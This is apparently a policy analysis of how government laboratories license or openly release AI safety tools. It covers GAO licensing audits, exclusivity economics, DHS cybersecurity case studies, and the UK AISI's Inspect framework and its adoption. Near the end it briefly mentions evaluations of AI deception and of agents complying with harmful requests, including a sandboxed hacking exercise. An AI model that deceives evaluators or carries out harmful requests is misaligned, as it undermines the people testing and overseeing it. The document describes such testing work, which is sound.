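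Small businesses held 107 of the 150 commercial licences in GAO's sample (those that let a company sell a product using the invention). At least 30 of the 150 went to start-ups, and the number could be higher because the agencies had no data on another 55. Several people told GAO that laboratories are unfriendly to start-ups and prefer the safety of large companies, but these figures suggest that this is at least partly wrong.

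Finding a customer should be easier for an AI safety tool, because a transfer office could contact all the leading developers in a week. But if those few companies say no, there may be nobody else to ask. Many inventions are also unfinished, which would be just as much of a problem for AI tools. When IDA did its survey, the Energy Department had a $14 million fund for developing promising inventions further, and an AI tool may need similar funding before a developer will try it.

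### Negotiating the licence

Once a company applies, the transfer office and the laboratory's lawyers negotiate the terms. The company must accept conditions that a private patent owner would not normally impose, such as the government's right to use the invention. NASA officials said that venture capital firms sometimes object to this when they fund a start-up. NIST officials said that march-in rights also worry companies at first, but that they generally relax when they learn that no agency has used them.

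The two sides also have to agree on a price, and GAO found that laboratories had little guidance on how to set one. Only 6 of the Energy Department's 17 laboratories provided documents covering any part of price-setting. NASA and NIH staff could look up what other laboratories in their agency had charged for similar inventions, but Defense and Energy staff generally could not. Several outsiders said the result could depend on which official handled the licence. Several years earlier, a transfer official had told IDA much the same about their own office.

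Only four of the 17 Department of Energy laboratories had documents connecting financial terms to the goal of getting inventions used. Some officials said that negotiation is an art and that written rules would not improve it. Inventions and companies do vary enough that negotiators need flexibility, but guidance can explain the purpose of the financial terms without setting the amounts. For example, it can explain that a large fee at signing gives the laboratory certain income but leaves the company with less to spend on development.

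The usual licence terms would also fit AI safety tools poorly. About 89 percent of the commercial licences in GAO's sample charged royalties, usually as a percentage of sales. An AI developer that uses a test or a security method internally may never sell a product containing it, so there is no obvious sales figure on which to base a royalty. Basing it on all the developer's revenue would be unreasonable, so the laboratory would have to charge a flat fee or nothing.

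The most common complaint was delay. People outside government told GAO that licensing takes anywhere from three months to more than two years, and that start-ups often need an answer within three months. GAO checked the dates on 132 commercial licences and found that about 60 percent took six months or less from application to signature. This is faster than the complaints suggest, but about 50 licences took longer, and the sample excludes companies that gave up. One NASA laboratory had once issued a licence in a week, while officials at a Navy laboratory called anything under six months "highly unusual".

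Congress has already removed one source of delay. In 1991 GAO warned that the 1980 reforms had lengthened negotiations and might be discouraging businesses. Before granting an exclusive licence, an agency had to advertise the invention for three months and then give 60 days' notice. In 2000 Congress cut this to 15 days. Negotiations still took a long time afterwards, so the remaining delay must come mostly from the agencies' procedures and from the companies.

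IDA reports that at one laboratory, nine people had to approve each CRADA or contract for outside work, which took about six months. Some laboratories said they had lost deals because they never got round to approving them. But many transfer staff blamed the companies for the worst delays.

### After the signature

After a company signs a licence, someone has to check that it reports its progress, pays on time and develops or uses the invention. One person told GAO that an agency did not contact a licensee for two years after signing, and others said some companies don't pay unless the laboratory chases them. NASA and NIH have systems that remind staff to follow up, but both said they lacked the people to monitor a growing number of licences.

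Poor monitoring does the most harm when one company has exclusive rights. If that company shelves the chip method, no other developer can use it until the laboratory notices and takes the licence back. If the laboratory hears nothing from the company for two years, model weights could go without this protection for all that time.

Laboratories also struggle to measure what licensing achieves, and mostly count patents, licences and revenue. Most transfer staff could not give IDA a clear definition of success for their laboratory. Relying on revenue can also damage the transfer office. One agency cut its transfer staff from ten people to one after a single profitable licence expired.

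### What agencies changed after the 2018 audit

GAO made seven recommendations and has since marked all of them as implemented. They were narrower than the problems it found. In four, GAO asked the agencies to write down how they set financial terms. In the other three, it asked NIST to report licensing problems to Congress more fully, make clear that financial terms should help get inventions used, and help agencies share information about comparable licences.

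NASA and NIH posted guidance online in 2018, the Energy Department published its laboratories' practices in April 2019, and the Defense Department revised its instructions in September 2022. NIST opened an online forum for federal transfer staff in 2021. In March 2023, it changed the licensing regulations to state that agencies may consider payments as a way to encourage a company to develop an invention. NIST also lets agencies describe licensing problems in their annual reports but doesn't require them to.

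None of these changes requires a laboratory to answer a company sooner, look harder for a licensee or check what happens after a license is signed. GAO's marking a recommendation as "implemented" is therefore weak evidence that licensing has become easier. GAO has applied that label generously before, marking the Environmental Protection Agency's response to the 1992 advice on royalties as implemented while noting that the action was "not fully responsive".

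### What the figures show

Between fiscal years 1981 and 1990, 12 agencies and 16 contractor-operated Department of Energy laboratories obtained 11,075 patents and earned $37.5 million from licences, or about $3,400 per patent, according to GAO. This average somewhat understates the patents' earning potential, because those from the end of the decade had barely had time to earn anything, and annual income rose from $348,000 to $9.4 million over the period. Even so, most of these patents did not make much money.

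Income has since grown a great deal, though unevenly. Federal laboratories earned about $185 million from 5,492 income-bearing licences in fiscal year 2013, according to the trade news site ExecutiveBiz. In 2022, when regulators approved or authorised two Covid-19 vaccines that used its technology, NIH alone received $704 million in royalties, its highest annual total. Successes on this scale come from medicine, so they are a poor guide to what an AI tool might earn. Only 15 of the 222 licences in GAO's 2018 audit included a computer technology patent, compared with 49 that included a biotechnology patent.

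NIST is a closer comparison, because it houses the US government's AI testing centre. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Annual Report on Technology Transfer* (2025) gives these figures for its patent licences:

| Fiscal year | New licences | Average months to grant | Shortest and longest, in months | Licence income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12 | 18 | 1 and 25 | $79,344 |
| 2021 | 7 | 2 | 2 and 2 | $36,399 |
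| 2022 | 11 | 11 | 1 and 29 | $98,022 |
| 2023 | 9 | 9 | 2 and 14 | $27,418 |
| 2024 | 6 | 4 | 4 and 4 | $66,596 |

Over the five years, NIST's researchers disclosed 320 inventions, and the institute obtained 134 patents, granted 45 new licences and earned about $308,000. A single licence produced 42 percent of the income in 2024. With so few licences, one slow negotiation can change the average a lot, so the fall from 18 months to 4 does not prove that NIST has become faster.

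The same tables have a line for licences of anything other than inventions, such as software. NIST reported none in any of the five years, which is unsurprising because its employees' code has no US copyright. Even if every AI developer used a free NIST test, that would add nothing to the institute's patents, licences or royalties. A 2019 overview by RTI International, a research organisation, includes public software downloads among the ways agencies transfer technology, which at least makes free software visible.

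NIST's CRADA counts also need careful reading. The 2,620 it reported as active in 2024 include routine services such as calibrating instruments and accrediting laboratories. NIST reported 1,212 new CRADAs that year but lists only 234 in its summary for 2025, probably because the summary uses a narrower definition.

Government-wide figures are also published late. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2020 Technology Transfer Summary Report to the President and Congress* (2022) came out about two years after the period it covers, and the 2017 edition took nearly four. By the time Congress learns how many AI tools the laboratories licensed, developers may have stopped using those tools.

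### Licensing time against model releases

Suppose an AI developer releases a new main model every four months and applies to NIST for a licence on the day one comes out. At NIST's 2024 average of four months, the licence would be ready for the next model. At the 2020 average of 18 months, the developer would have released four more models before the licence was signed. At 29 months, the longest time in the table, it would have released seven.

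These figures exclude the time spent disclosing the invention, preparing the patent application and finding a company, because NIST starts counting only when it acknowledges the company's written request and agrees to negotiate. But the two years it takes to get a patent do not have to add to the delay, because laboratories can license an invention while the application is pending.

The delay matters more for some tools than for others. A test built around the weaknesses of current models could be useless after 18 months. The chip method would probably still be useful, since it doesn't depend on which model the weights belong to, and a manufacturer would need a long time to build it into a product anyway. Patent licensing therefore suits protective hardware much better than evaluation software.

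Laboratories could shorten the wait for the tools they do patent. NASA offers start-ups standard licences with no negotiation, and an agency could write something similar for AI developers. A laboratory could also grant short evaluation licences, which would let a developer's engineers test an invention such as the chip method on their own machines before the two sides agree on commercial terms. Of the 222 licences GAO reviewed, 72 were non-commercial, a category that includes research and evaluation licences. Licensees paid nothing for 18 percent of the 72.

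## When exclusive rights help adoption and when they hinder it

When a company wants a laboratory's invention, the laboratory has to decide whether to give that company exclusive rights. A government-operated laboratory may do so only if exclusivity is a reasonable and necessary incentive, which depends mostly on how much work the tool still needs and how many developers would buy it.

The case for exclusive rights rests on the cost of finishing a prototype. The officials who wanted copyright in federal software argued that a firm that pays for this work may find a rival selling much the same product more cheaply. A sensible firm that expects this will not start the work. *The Wandering Scholars* (2025), a study of how universities commercialise research, links the debate before the Bayh-Dole Act to a long-held worry that many university discoveries never deliver their potential benefits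 to society.

Exclusive rights can hinder adoption by raising prices. Any price keeps out some developers who would have gained from using a program, even though another copy costs almost nothing, and a seller without competitors will usually charge more. Losing developers also makes a test less useful to those who stay, because people use the scores to compare models. If only two developers run a test, they can learn little from their scores about how their models compare with everyone else's.

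### A worked illustration

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Forty developers could use a finished tool, and its value to them is spread evenly from zero to $1 million. The average is $500,000, so the tool is worth $20 million in total.

An exclusive seller that charges everybody the same price earns the most at $500,000, when 20 developers buy and it takes in $10 million. It would have 24 customers at $400,000 and 16 at $600,000, but would take in $9.6 million at either price.

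Now suppose that finishing the tool costs $6 million. The seller's 20 customers pay $500,000 each, so the seller makes a profit of $4 million. The customers value the tool at $750,000 each on average, so together they gain $5 million, and the net benefit is $9 million. If the government pays the $6 million instead and releases the tool openly, all 40 developers use it and the net benefit is $14 million. The extra $5 million is what the tool is worth to the 20 developers who would not pay the seller's price. If the laboratory releases the prototype unfinished and nobody pays for the remaining work, nobody can use it.

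The last column of this table adds a benefit to the public of $1 million for each developer that adopts the tool.

| Terms | Developers using the tool | Worth to those developers | Cost of finishing | Net benefit | Net benefit including the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive licence | 20 | $15 million | $6 million | $9 million | $29 million |
| Government pays, open release | 40 | $20 million | $6 million | $14 million | $54 million |
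| Open release, unfinished | 0 | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Open release does better only because someone else paid to finish the tool. An agency with no money for that work should grant the exclusive licence, because its choice is between $9 million and nothing. The government might also be worse than a firm at turning prototypes into products. If it had to spend $11 million on work that a firm could do for $6 million, open release would be no better than exclusivity.

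Exclusivity can also fail to get a worthwhile tool finished. If a tool is worth $20 million to its users but the seller can earn only $10 million from it, the seller will not invest when finishing it costs between $10 million and $20 million.

Counting the public's benefit widens the gap between open release and exclusivity from $5 million to $25 million. The seller's price doesn't change, because the public pays the seller nothing for the harm it avoids. But the benefit also increases the loss from leaving the tool unfinished, since even the exclusive licence is now worth $29 million more than having no tool. So a large public benefit is mainly an argument for public funding. Without that funding, the benefit strengthens the case for an exclusive licence.

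Exclusivity looks worse for a shared test, which is worth more to each developer when more of them run it. Suppose developers get the test's full value only if all 40 run it, and half the value if 20 do. The seller's best price then drops to about $220,000. About 27 developers buy at that price, so the seller takes in roughly $5.9 million. It needs $6 million, so it no longer invests.

### When there are only five buyers

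Few companies train the most capable models, so for some tools five buyers may be more realistic than forty. Suppose the tool is worth $100,000, $300,000, $500,000, $700,000 and $900,000 to them, or $2.5 million in total. The seller's best price is still $500,000, but it now brings in only $1.5 million from three customers. No firm would spend $6 million to finish this tool, even with exclusive rights, and its value to the developers alone wouldn't justify that cost. But if each adopter also spares the public $1 million of harm, the tool is worth $7.5 million when all five adopt it. It is then worth finishing, but only a public or charitable funder has a reason to pay for it.

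Large developers might value a good tool much more highly than this. If each of the five valuations were eight times as high, the tool would again be worth $20 million in total. By charging $4 million, the seller could get three customers and $12 million, enough to cover the cost. It could also negotiate a separate price with each developer and perhaps sell to all five, so exclusive rights would not necessarily keep any developer from using the tool. But each customer would know that the seller needed its business, and would bargain hard.

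Five developers could also share the cost of finishing the tool themselves, at $1.2 million each. The one that values it at $800,000 would refuse, and each of the others would prefer to let the rest pay. Still, an agreement is conceivable with five companies, but would be very difficult with forty.

Exclusivity is riskiest when the licensee is one of the five developers. An independent security firm wants as many customers as it can get, whereas a developer might prefer that its rivals not have the tool. If the tool protects model weights from theft, withholding it from rivals would deprive the public of most of the benefit.

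### What case studies of university inventions found

In *How do university inventions get into practice?* (2002), Jeannette Colyvas and her co-authors studied eleven inventions from Columbia and Stanford. Patents and other intellectual property rights seemed to matter most for early-stage inventions, which needed much more development, and least for those that companies could use more or less immediately. This fits the illustration, because a firm doesn't need protection during development if it has nothing left to develop. For a ready-to-use invention, a licence fee mostly makes money for the university and may put some users off.

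The study covers only eleven cases from two leading universities, and nobody can observe what would have happened to the same invention on different terms. It is still more informative than totals of patents and licences. The number of American universities with a licensing office rose from about 20 in 1980 to 200 in 1990, and university patents also rose steeply, but neither figure shows whether companies used more of the inventions.

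Industry surveys also suggest that licences matter less in most fields than the attention they get implies. A 2002 study by Cohen and colleagues, described by the National Academies, asked industrial research managers how they learned from universities and public laboratories. Pharmaceutical executives gave patents and licences more weight than did managers in other industries, who rated them below publications, conferences, informal contact and consulting. AI is probably closer to those other industries, because its researchers publish quickly and often change employers.

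### Mosaic and Apache

In the 1990s, the publicly funded National Center for Supercomputing Applications (NCSA) at the University of Illinois wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, and HTTPd, a server program that sends web pages to browsers. The university licensed Mosaic through a company called Spyglass but let anyone take HTTPd, including its source code, without restriction. *Digital Dark Matter and the Economic Contribution of Apache* (Greenstein and Nagle, 2013) recounts the history of both programs and estimates what the server was worth.

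Mosaic earned the university millions of dollars. Its licensee passed the browser on to more than a hundred other firms, including Microsoft, so it reached many users through a single licensee. But owning the code gave the university little protection when many of the programmers left in April 1994, founded Netscape and wrote a new browser from scratch. Netscape never paid the university a licence fee, and in its third year it sold more than $500 million of software.

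Robert McCool, HTTPd's lead programmer, left for Netscape in the same year. The webmasters who relied on HTTPd kept making their own improvements, and by early 1995 eight versions were in wide use, each with features that the others lacked. The eight teams then combined their work into one program, Apache. By 2013 Apache ran 57 percent of the million busiest websites.

To estimate Apache's value, Greenstein and Nagle checked a random 1 percent of American internet addresses, nearly 16 million of them, and found 44,211 Apache servers, which implied about 4.3 million in the whole country. They estimated that replacing them all with Microsoft's competing product would cost $2 billion with the version of Windows they thought most comparable, priced at $469. With the most expensive version, priced at $2,999, it would cost $12.8 billion, equal to 8.7 percent of the country's stock of packaged software.

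The $2 billion estimate may be too low, because it leaves out servers on companies' internal networks and because competition from a free product may have held down Microsoft's prices. It may also be too high, because the Windows price covers a whole operating system and some Apache users would have gone without a server rather than pay $2,999. More importantly, the estimate includes everything that volunteers and companies added to Apache over about 16 years. It does not measure the benefit of releasing HTTPd openly, because nobody knows what HTTPd would have become under an exclusive licence.

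The history is more useful than the number. HTTPd already worked, and its users were able and willing to repair it. Engineers at AI developers are in much the same position with evaluation software. The history also shows a weakness of open release. After McCool left, nobody was in charge of the program until its users organised themselves.

A laboratory that judged itself by licence income would have counted Mosaic as a success and HTTPd as a failure. National economic statistics similarly miss much of the value of free software, because they mostly record things people pay for. Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein later tracked how organisations used and upgraded free server software in *Hidden Software and Veiled Value Creation*, and found that the updates can distort the results of studies of why firms become more productive.

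### The Transition to Practice licences

The best American record of licensing government security tools comes from Transition to Practice, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) started in 2012. Each year it chose about eight fairly mature cybersecurity tools, mostly from national laboratories, and supported them for three years. It trained the inventors, paid for testing and trial installations, and showed the tools to investors and possible customers at events around the country.

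In August 2015 the Department of Homeland Security reported that companies had licensed four of the programme's 24 tools. By April 2017, eight of 40 had reached the market, according to CyberScoop's *Malware sniffer is latest cyber technology to get DHS push toward marketplace*. FCW's *National Lab offers tech test drives to business* (2017) reported 19 licensed technologies that December. DHS counted a tool as a success when somebody licensed or released it, so these totals don't show how many organisations used the tools. Three of the first four licences had very different outcomes.

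PathScan, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, looks for intruders already inside a network. It models the normal traffic between each pair of computers and watches for unusual chains of connections, which can mean somebody is moving from machine to machine. DHS picked it in 2012. In 2015 the consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY) became the only company allowed to offer it to private customers, according to Fierce Sensors' *EY and Los Alamos National Laboratory Make New Cybersecurity Tools Available*.

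Carrier Management (2015) reported that it took about three years to reach that licence, and that some security specialists doubted the tool would still be relevant. Vikram Phatak, who ran a company that tested security products, pointed out that attacks had become more sophisticated since 2012. He said he knew of no government cybersecurity technology that had been a major commercial success.

PathScan brought in more than $10 million and was sold to some of the largest companies in the United States, according to *Joshua Neil*, a short University of Washington biography of one of its inventors. The biography is not a neutral source, and it doesn't say how many years the revenue covers. For a firm of EY's size, $10 million is modest. Still, exclusivity probably suited PathScan better than it would suit a testing library, because companies need help installing such a tool and interpreting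 its alarms, and EY could sell that help with the software. Neil moved to Microsoft in 2018 to lead a threat detection team, and his move may have spread Los Alamos's knowledge as much as the licence did.

Hyperion, from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, works out what a program would do without running it, so it can find malicious code that nobody has seen before. Licensing it was difficult, even though Oak Ridge is run by a contractor and could use copyright. Hyperion had at least five funding sources and several groups of authors, according to the Federal Laboratory Consortium's *Commercial Licensing of the Hyperion Cyber Security Computer Code*. Reviewers also found that it contained open-source code whose terms would have prevented a commercial licence, so the researchers had to write replacements. Preparing the software and sorting out the rights took almost a year.

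The licensee, R&K Cyber Solutions, had 12 employees and $3 million in annual sales, E&E News reported. Its 2015 licence was non-exclusive, and the two sides later had to renegotiate it so that the company could raise outside money. R&K moved the project into a new company, Lenvio, which put what the laboratory called substantial funds and time into making a reliable product. In April 2017 Lenvio obtained an exclusive licence, which its chief executive said would make the company more competitive (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Lenvio Inc. exclusively licenses ORNL malware behavior detection technology*, 2017).

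So some of the investment came before the exclusive rights, which counts against the argument that firms won't invest without them. But R&K may have expected to get exclusivity later, and it could not have kept spending indefinitely without investors. Hyperion's inventors later wrote that R&K's original licence was exclusive, which would make the early investment consistent with the argument, but the laboratory's 2017 announcement contradicts this.

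Lenvio eventually became CodeHunter, which launched an online malware-hunting service in December 2021, nine years after DHS chose Hyperion. CodeHunter still seems to use Hyperion's technology. Hyperion stored its descriptions of attacks as "Behavior Specification Units", and CodeHunter's user guide, *Welcome* (2025), uses the same term for the current product. In 2026 the company was extending the product to check software for risks throughout its development, according to TechIntelPro's *CodeHunter expands platform to secure enterprise software supply chain from AI threats*. That is a good result for a laboratory prototype, but nine years would be far too long for most AI tests.

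Oak Ridge based Hyperion partly on FX, an earlier program written by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, which had published the source code. Prowell, Sayre and colleagues (2022) noted in *Automated Vulnerability Detection (AVUD) for Compiled Smart Grid Software* that this code no longer seemed to be available anywhere. The exclusive licence gave its holder a reason to maintain Hyperion, but apparently nobody had a similar reason to maintain FX. Publishing FX had still helped, because Oak Ridge could build on it.

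Quantum encryption from Los Alamos had the worst outcome. In September 2014 the laboratory gave Whitewood Encryption Systems exclusive licences to several patents. *Quantum-key distribution goes to market in LANL tech transfer agreement* (Laser Focus World, 2014) called the deal the laboratory's largest information technology agreement ever. Whitewood sold a computer card that generates the truly random numbers encryption needs. The laboratory had spent decades on the underlying technology, and its chief technology officer presented the deal as a model in *Addressing Cybersecurity* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2016).

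By mid-2018 Whitewood's parent company had liquidated it, according to Edison Group's *Introduction*, an analysts' report on the parent. DHS had counted the technology among its successes the year before. Start-ups often fail, and Whitewood might have failed whatever its licensing terms. But when an exclusive licensee closes, no other company can take over its customers until it is clear who holds the rights. If there had been several licensees, at least one might have carried on.

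These cases can't settle whether exclusivity raises adoption. DHS chose tools it already thought were promising and gave them all a lot of help, and there was no comparable group of tools without that help. The cases show that a small company may need exclusive rights to attract investors, and that having those rights does not guarantee many customers.

### Terms between exclusive and open

Laboratories can grant one licensee exclusive rights in some fields of use and still license the invention to others in the remaining fields. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Licensing Technology*, for example, lists commercial, research and government use as separate purposes for which the laboratory licenses inventions.

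Field-of-use terms suit security tools that have customers outside AI. Suppose that in the illustration, banks would also pay $8 million for the tool. A firm with exclusive rights to sell to banks could cover the $6 million cost from those sales alone, and the laboratory could give all 40 AI developers the finished version for free. The licence would have to cover the finished version, because a right to the original prototype wouldn't help the developers much. This approach doesn't work for a test of whether a model gives dangerous answers, because banks have little reason to buy one.

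A laboratory can also limit how long exclusivity lasts. Suppose the tool in the illustration is useful for five years and its exclusive seller takes in $2 million a year. After four years the seller has made $8 million, enough to cover the $6 million and leave a profit. If the tool then becomes free, the net benefit over the five years is $10 million, compared with $9 million if exclusivity lasts throughout. The gain is small and depends on the tool having a long life. If new models made the tool useless after two years, the seller would take in only $4 million, so it would not invest. Time limits therefore make sense for hardware that protects weights, but not for most tests.

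Under open core, the main program is free and a company sells extra features, hosting or support. Apache has no large support department, but other firms sell services around it, and IBM built a commercial server on top of it. Code written by federal employees works a little like open core by default, since companies can sell their own additions to it. A company selling extras may keep the most useful features for paying customers and let the free version fall behind.

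Dual licensing offers the same code on two sets of terms. Anyone can use it for free under a copyleft licence, and a company that wants to keep its improvements private pays for a commercial licence. The licensor must control the copyright in all the code, so NIST could not dual-license software written by its employees. The restrictive open-source code inside Hyperion would also have been an obstacle.

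Dual licensing would also earn little from AI developers. Most copyleft licences apply only when somebody distributes the program, so a developer that runs a safety test on its own machines could use the free version and keep its changes private without paying. Dual licensing works better when the customers are security companies that want to build the code into products.

A trial licence lets a laboratory put off deciding whether to grant exclusive rights. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory offers a two-page exploratory licence that costs $1,000 and gives a company six months to try a technology, FCW reported. An entrepreneur and an investment firm each took out one of these licences to try the laboratory's tools for protecting industrial equipment. The laboratory introduced them, and the firm set up a company, Cynash, with the entrepreneur in charge, according to the Federal Laboratory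 Consortium. Cynash then took an exclusive licence for three of the tools.

### Choosing the terms

Open release is usually right for a tool that already works and whose users can program. Most evaluation software fits this description, and it is more useful when many people use it because they can compare results. An exclusive licence for Inspect, for example, would probably have reduced its use for little benefit. Some of these tools need money for maintenance after release, but selling one company exclusive rights is a poor way to raise it because fewer people would probably use the tool.

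Exclusivity makes more sense for a tool that needs years of costly work, is easy to copy once finished and has many possible customers. The method for detecting theft of model weights could be such a tool, if it also protects other valuable data. A chip company would have to design it into a product, test it and persuade customers to buy new hardware. Even then, the laboratory should limit the licence to the fields the company plans to serve, and take it back if the company stops making progress.

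Public funding works better than an exclusive licence or the release of a prototype when a tool is expensive to finish, has few buyers and mainly benefits people other than the buyers. An exclusive licence for such a tool would earn a company too little to be worthwhile unless the law required developers to buy it, and releasing an unfinished prototype would achieve nothing. Defences against the most capable state attackers may well fall into this group.

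Little money has been available for finishing tools. In January 2023 a later DHS programme gave seven laboratories a total of $1.1 million, or about $157,000 each, to move their technologies towards the market, according to Washington Technology's *DHS awards $1.1M to federal labs in contracts seeking ‘groundbreaking’ tech* (2023). ExecutiveGov reported that one of the projects was NIST's Artificial Intelligence Bug Finder. An award of that size might pay for a trial with one customer, but it would not be enough to turn a complicated prototype into a product.

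If a laboratory can't tell how much work remains, it should start with trial or non-exclusive licences. Oak Ridge could move from a non-exclusive licence to an exclusive one because R&K agreed to give up the old terms. With several licensees, all of them would have to agree. Open release is even harder to reverse, since people who already have the code can keep sharing it. But waiting also has drawbacks, and if a test will be out of date in a year, the laboratory should publish it, even if that may mean giving up a licence fee.

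If the best licensee is itself an AI developer, the laboratory should require the developer to offer the finished tool to its rivals at a price set in advance. If the developer refuses, a non-exclusive licence is safer, even if the government then has to pay for some of the work.

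## Open release by an agency that keeps maintaining the tool

AISI has kept working on Inspect since releasing it on 10 May 2024. It uses the software to run many of its own tests, so it has reason to maintain it.

### How Inspect runs a test

Inspect is a library for the programming language Python. To write a test, a tester supplies a dataset of questions and ideal answers, a solver (the steps the model follows to produce a reply) and a scorer that grades the reply. Inspect runs the test and saves the results in a log.

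AISI's *Inspect* documentation demonstrates this with a small test of computer security advice. The first two questions below are adapted from that test, and the other two and all the replies are invented.

| Question | Target answer | Model's reply | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which settings make a website's cookies more secure? | Secure, SameSite and HttpOnly | HttpOnly, Secure and SameSite | Correct |
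| How should a system store users' passwords? | With a strong salted hash, such as Argon2 or bcrypt | Encrypt them with a secret key | Incorrect |
| How can a program safely put a user's text into a database query? | Parameterised queries | Prepared statements | Correct |
| What protects an account after a thief learns the password? | A second factor, such as a code from an app | Two-factor authentication | Correct |

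The first two columns are the dataset. The solver prompts the model to answer briefly, as a security expert, then sends it each question and collects the reply. In this test, the scorer uses an AI model to judge whether each reply matches its target. A simple text comparison would mark the third reply wrong, because "prepared statements" and "parameterised queries" have no words in common, although programmers use them to mean much the same thing.

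The model got three of the four questions right, so its score is 0.75. Inspect can also report a standard error, which estimates how much the score would vary across different sets of similar questions. It is the standard deviation of the grades (here 0.5) divided by the square root of the number of questions (here 2), or 0.25. With a standard error that large, the score is of little use. With 400 questions and the same share of correct answers, the standard error would be about 0.02.

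The log records each question, reply and grade, so the tester can see that the model went wrong on passwords and can check the grading. By default, the model under test grades its own replies. This is a poor choice for a safety test, because a model that wrongly recommends encrypting passwords may also grade that answer as correct. Testers can choose a different model as the grader.

Tests of AI agents have the same parts but a more complicated solver. In one hacking exercise in the documentation, the model gets a Linux computer inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. It looks for a hidden string of text by repeatedly running commands and reading the results. It has three attempts and a limit of 30 messages. The scorer only checks whether the string appears in the model's answer.

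Testers can change one part of a test without changing the rest. For example, they can keep the questions and the scorer but give the model better tools to see whether its score rises. Switching to another company's model requires changing only one setting, because Inspect supports more than 20 model providers. Inspect also works with models on the tester's own machines, so a developer could test an unreleased model without sharing it with AISI or anyone else.

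### Why AISI gave it away

AISI could choose its own licence terms under Crown copyright, and it released Inspect under the MIT licence. This licence allows merging and sublicensing, according to the open-source news site It's FOSS, so a security company could build Inspect into its own product and sell that product on its own terms. Nobody has to publish their changes or tell AISI that they use the software. That makes Inspect easier to adopt, but AISI has a harder time counting its users.

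The UK government expected open release to allow a consistent approach to AI safety tests around the world. Ian Hogarth, who chaired AISI, described the release as a way to give back to open-source AI developers.

J.J. Allaire, who created Inspect, gave more reasons in *Case Study* (Allaire, 2024). He argued that open code builds trust because independent researchers can check the methods, and that outside contributors improve the software. He also expected open release to give AISI influence over the standards that others follow. He wrote this within months of the release, so it is better evidence of AISI's hopes than of the results.

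### What came after the release

Most of the ready-made tests are in a separate library, Inspect Evals. AISI launched it in November 2024 with Arcadia Impact, a London non-profit, and the Vector Institute, a Canadian research centre. Before then, people who wanted to run a published test often had to use research code that nobody maintained. The library had more than 70 tests by July 2025 and more than 200 by June 2026. It includes tests of scientific knowledge (GPQA), hacking (Cybench) and whether an agent will carry out harmful requests (AgentHarm).

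Volunteers wrote many of the early versions. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes how Arcadia organised them into groups of five to ten engineers, each under a project manager, for five weeks at a time. Each volunteer first wrote a plan for turning a published test into an Inspect test, and a manager and another volunteer reviewed the plan. AISI paid for development and maintenance, and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for coordinating the volunteers.

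Inspect itself has also had many contributors. AISI counted more than 50 by late 2024, some of them at leading AI companies and other governments' safety institutes, and more than 240 by June 2026. But a few people have proposed most of the changes to its code. Ecosyste.ms' *inspect-ai*, a page of statistics on the project from August 2025, lists 155 accounts that had proposed changes. Three of them made 1,000 of the 1,613 proposals, and two of those three carry Allaire's name.

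Some outsiders have still made large contributions. *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, a progress report on the grants site Manifund, describes a programmer who planned to work on the project for two months and stayed for seven. The maintainers accepted 56 of the programmer's changes across the Inspect projects, including support for a Google model that operates a computer.

Allaire has since founded Meridian Labs, a non-profit that now develops Inspect with AISI. Updates remain frequent. AISI's *inspect-ai* (2026) records version 0.3.271 on 26 September 2026, and by 23 November Inspect Evals required version 0.3.285 or later.

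AISI also found that Inspect alone wasn't enough to run demanding tests at scale. Testers need somewhere safe to run an agent's code, a way to control what they spend on models, and a lot of computing power. AISI wrote that most teams build all this from scratch and rarely document it. Its Engineering Playbook, released in June 2026, divides the work into five layers:

- Evaluate covers writing and running the tests, mainly with Inspect.
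- Isolate covers sandboxes, with stronger containment for riskier tests.
- Connect covers access to model providers, including records of who used which model and at what cost.
- Run gives researchers a machine, data and computing power.
- Scale covers hosting the largest open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) on supercomputers.

Organisations can adopt one layer without the others. The Playbook covers much of the engineering usually needed to turn a prototype into a product, though for some layers it provides advice but no code.

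### Who uses Inspect

The best evidence comes from independent evaluators that gave up their own software. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had run tens of thousands of test samples on its own framework. In November 2024, after a three-month trial, it announced that it would build all its new tests on Inspect.

Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* lists several drawbacks of the switch. Moving existing tests might take weeks and introduce new bugs, Apollo would have less control over the design, and Inspect lacked some of the automatic code checks that Apollo valued. But Apollo expected Inspect to provide features that would have taken it months to build, such as secure sandboxes for agents, and a common framework would make it easier to share tests with partners. AISI's team often answered complicated questions within hours, and sometimes added a feature the morning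 after Apollo asked for it. Apollo also adopted Inspect partly because it expected AISI to maintain the software for at least a few years.

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, made a similar choice. On the home page for Vivaria, its earlier testing software, METR says it is moving to Inspect and recommends Inspect for new projects. METR then went beyond trying Inspect out and built Hawk, a platform that runs Inspect tests on many cloud machines at once. A member of its staff told AISI that Inspect was "absolutely central" to its evaluations.

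At least one other government uses the tests. Arcadia Impact's *Inspect Evals*, a funding appeal from autumn 2025, lists CAISI as a user, along with METR and RAND. It quotes an AISI employee who wrote that CAISI had based its version of Cybench on the one in Inspect Evals. Two CAISI employees also sent Arcadia detailed feedback. AISI says other government institutions have adopted Inspect but doesn't name them. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that AISI showed the Playbook in Seoul to a ten-member network of government AI institutes, which shows only that the other institutes know about it.

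Researchers outside government have adopted Inspect too. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes an Inspect-based tool that looks for flaws in multiple-choice tests. It also names AstaBench as another testing project that uses Inspect.

Among the leading developers, the clearest evidence of Inspect's use comes from Anthropic. In 2025 it released Petri, a program in which one AI model plays out scenarios with another to look for behaviour such as deception. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*, Anthropic built Petri on Inspect and used it to evaluate Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 before Petri's public release. Some of those evaluations may have run on earlier code that didn't use Inspect, but Anthropic's engineers knew Inspect well enough to build Petri on it.

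Anthropic, which built Petri with the help of a government tool, later handed it to Meridian Labs. Anthropic's *Donating open source Petri* explains that the company wanted Petri to be independent of any AI developer so that people would trust its results. Meridian now develops it with AISI's red team, according to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, so the government helps to maintain it.
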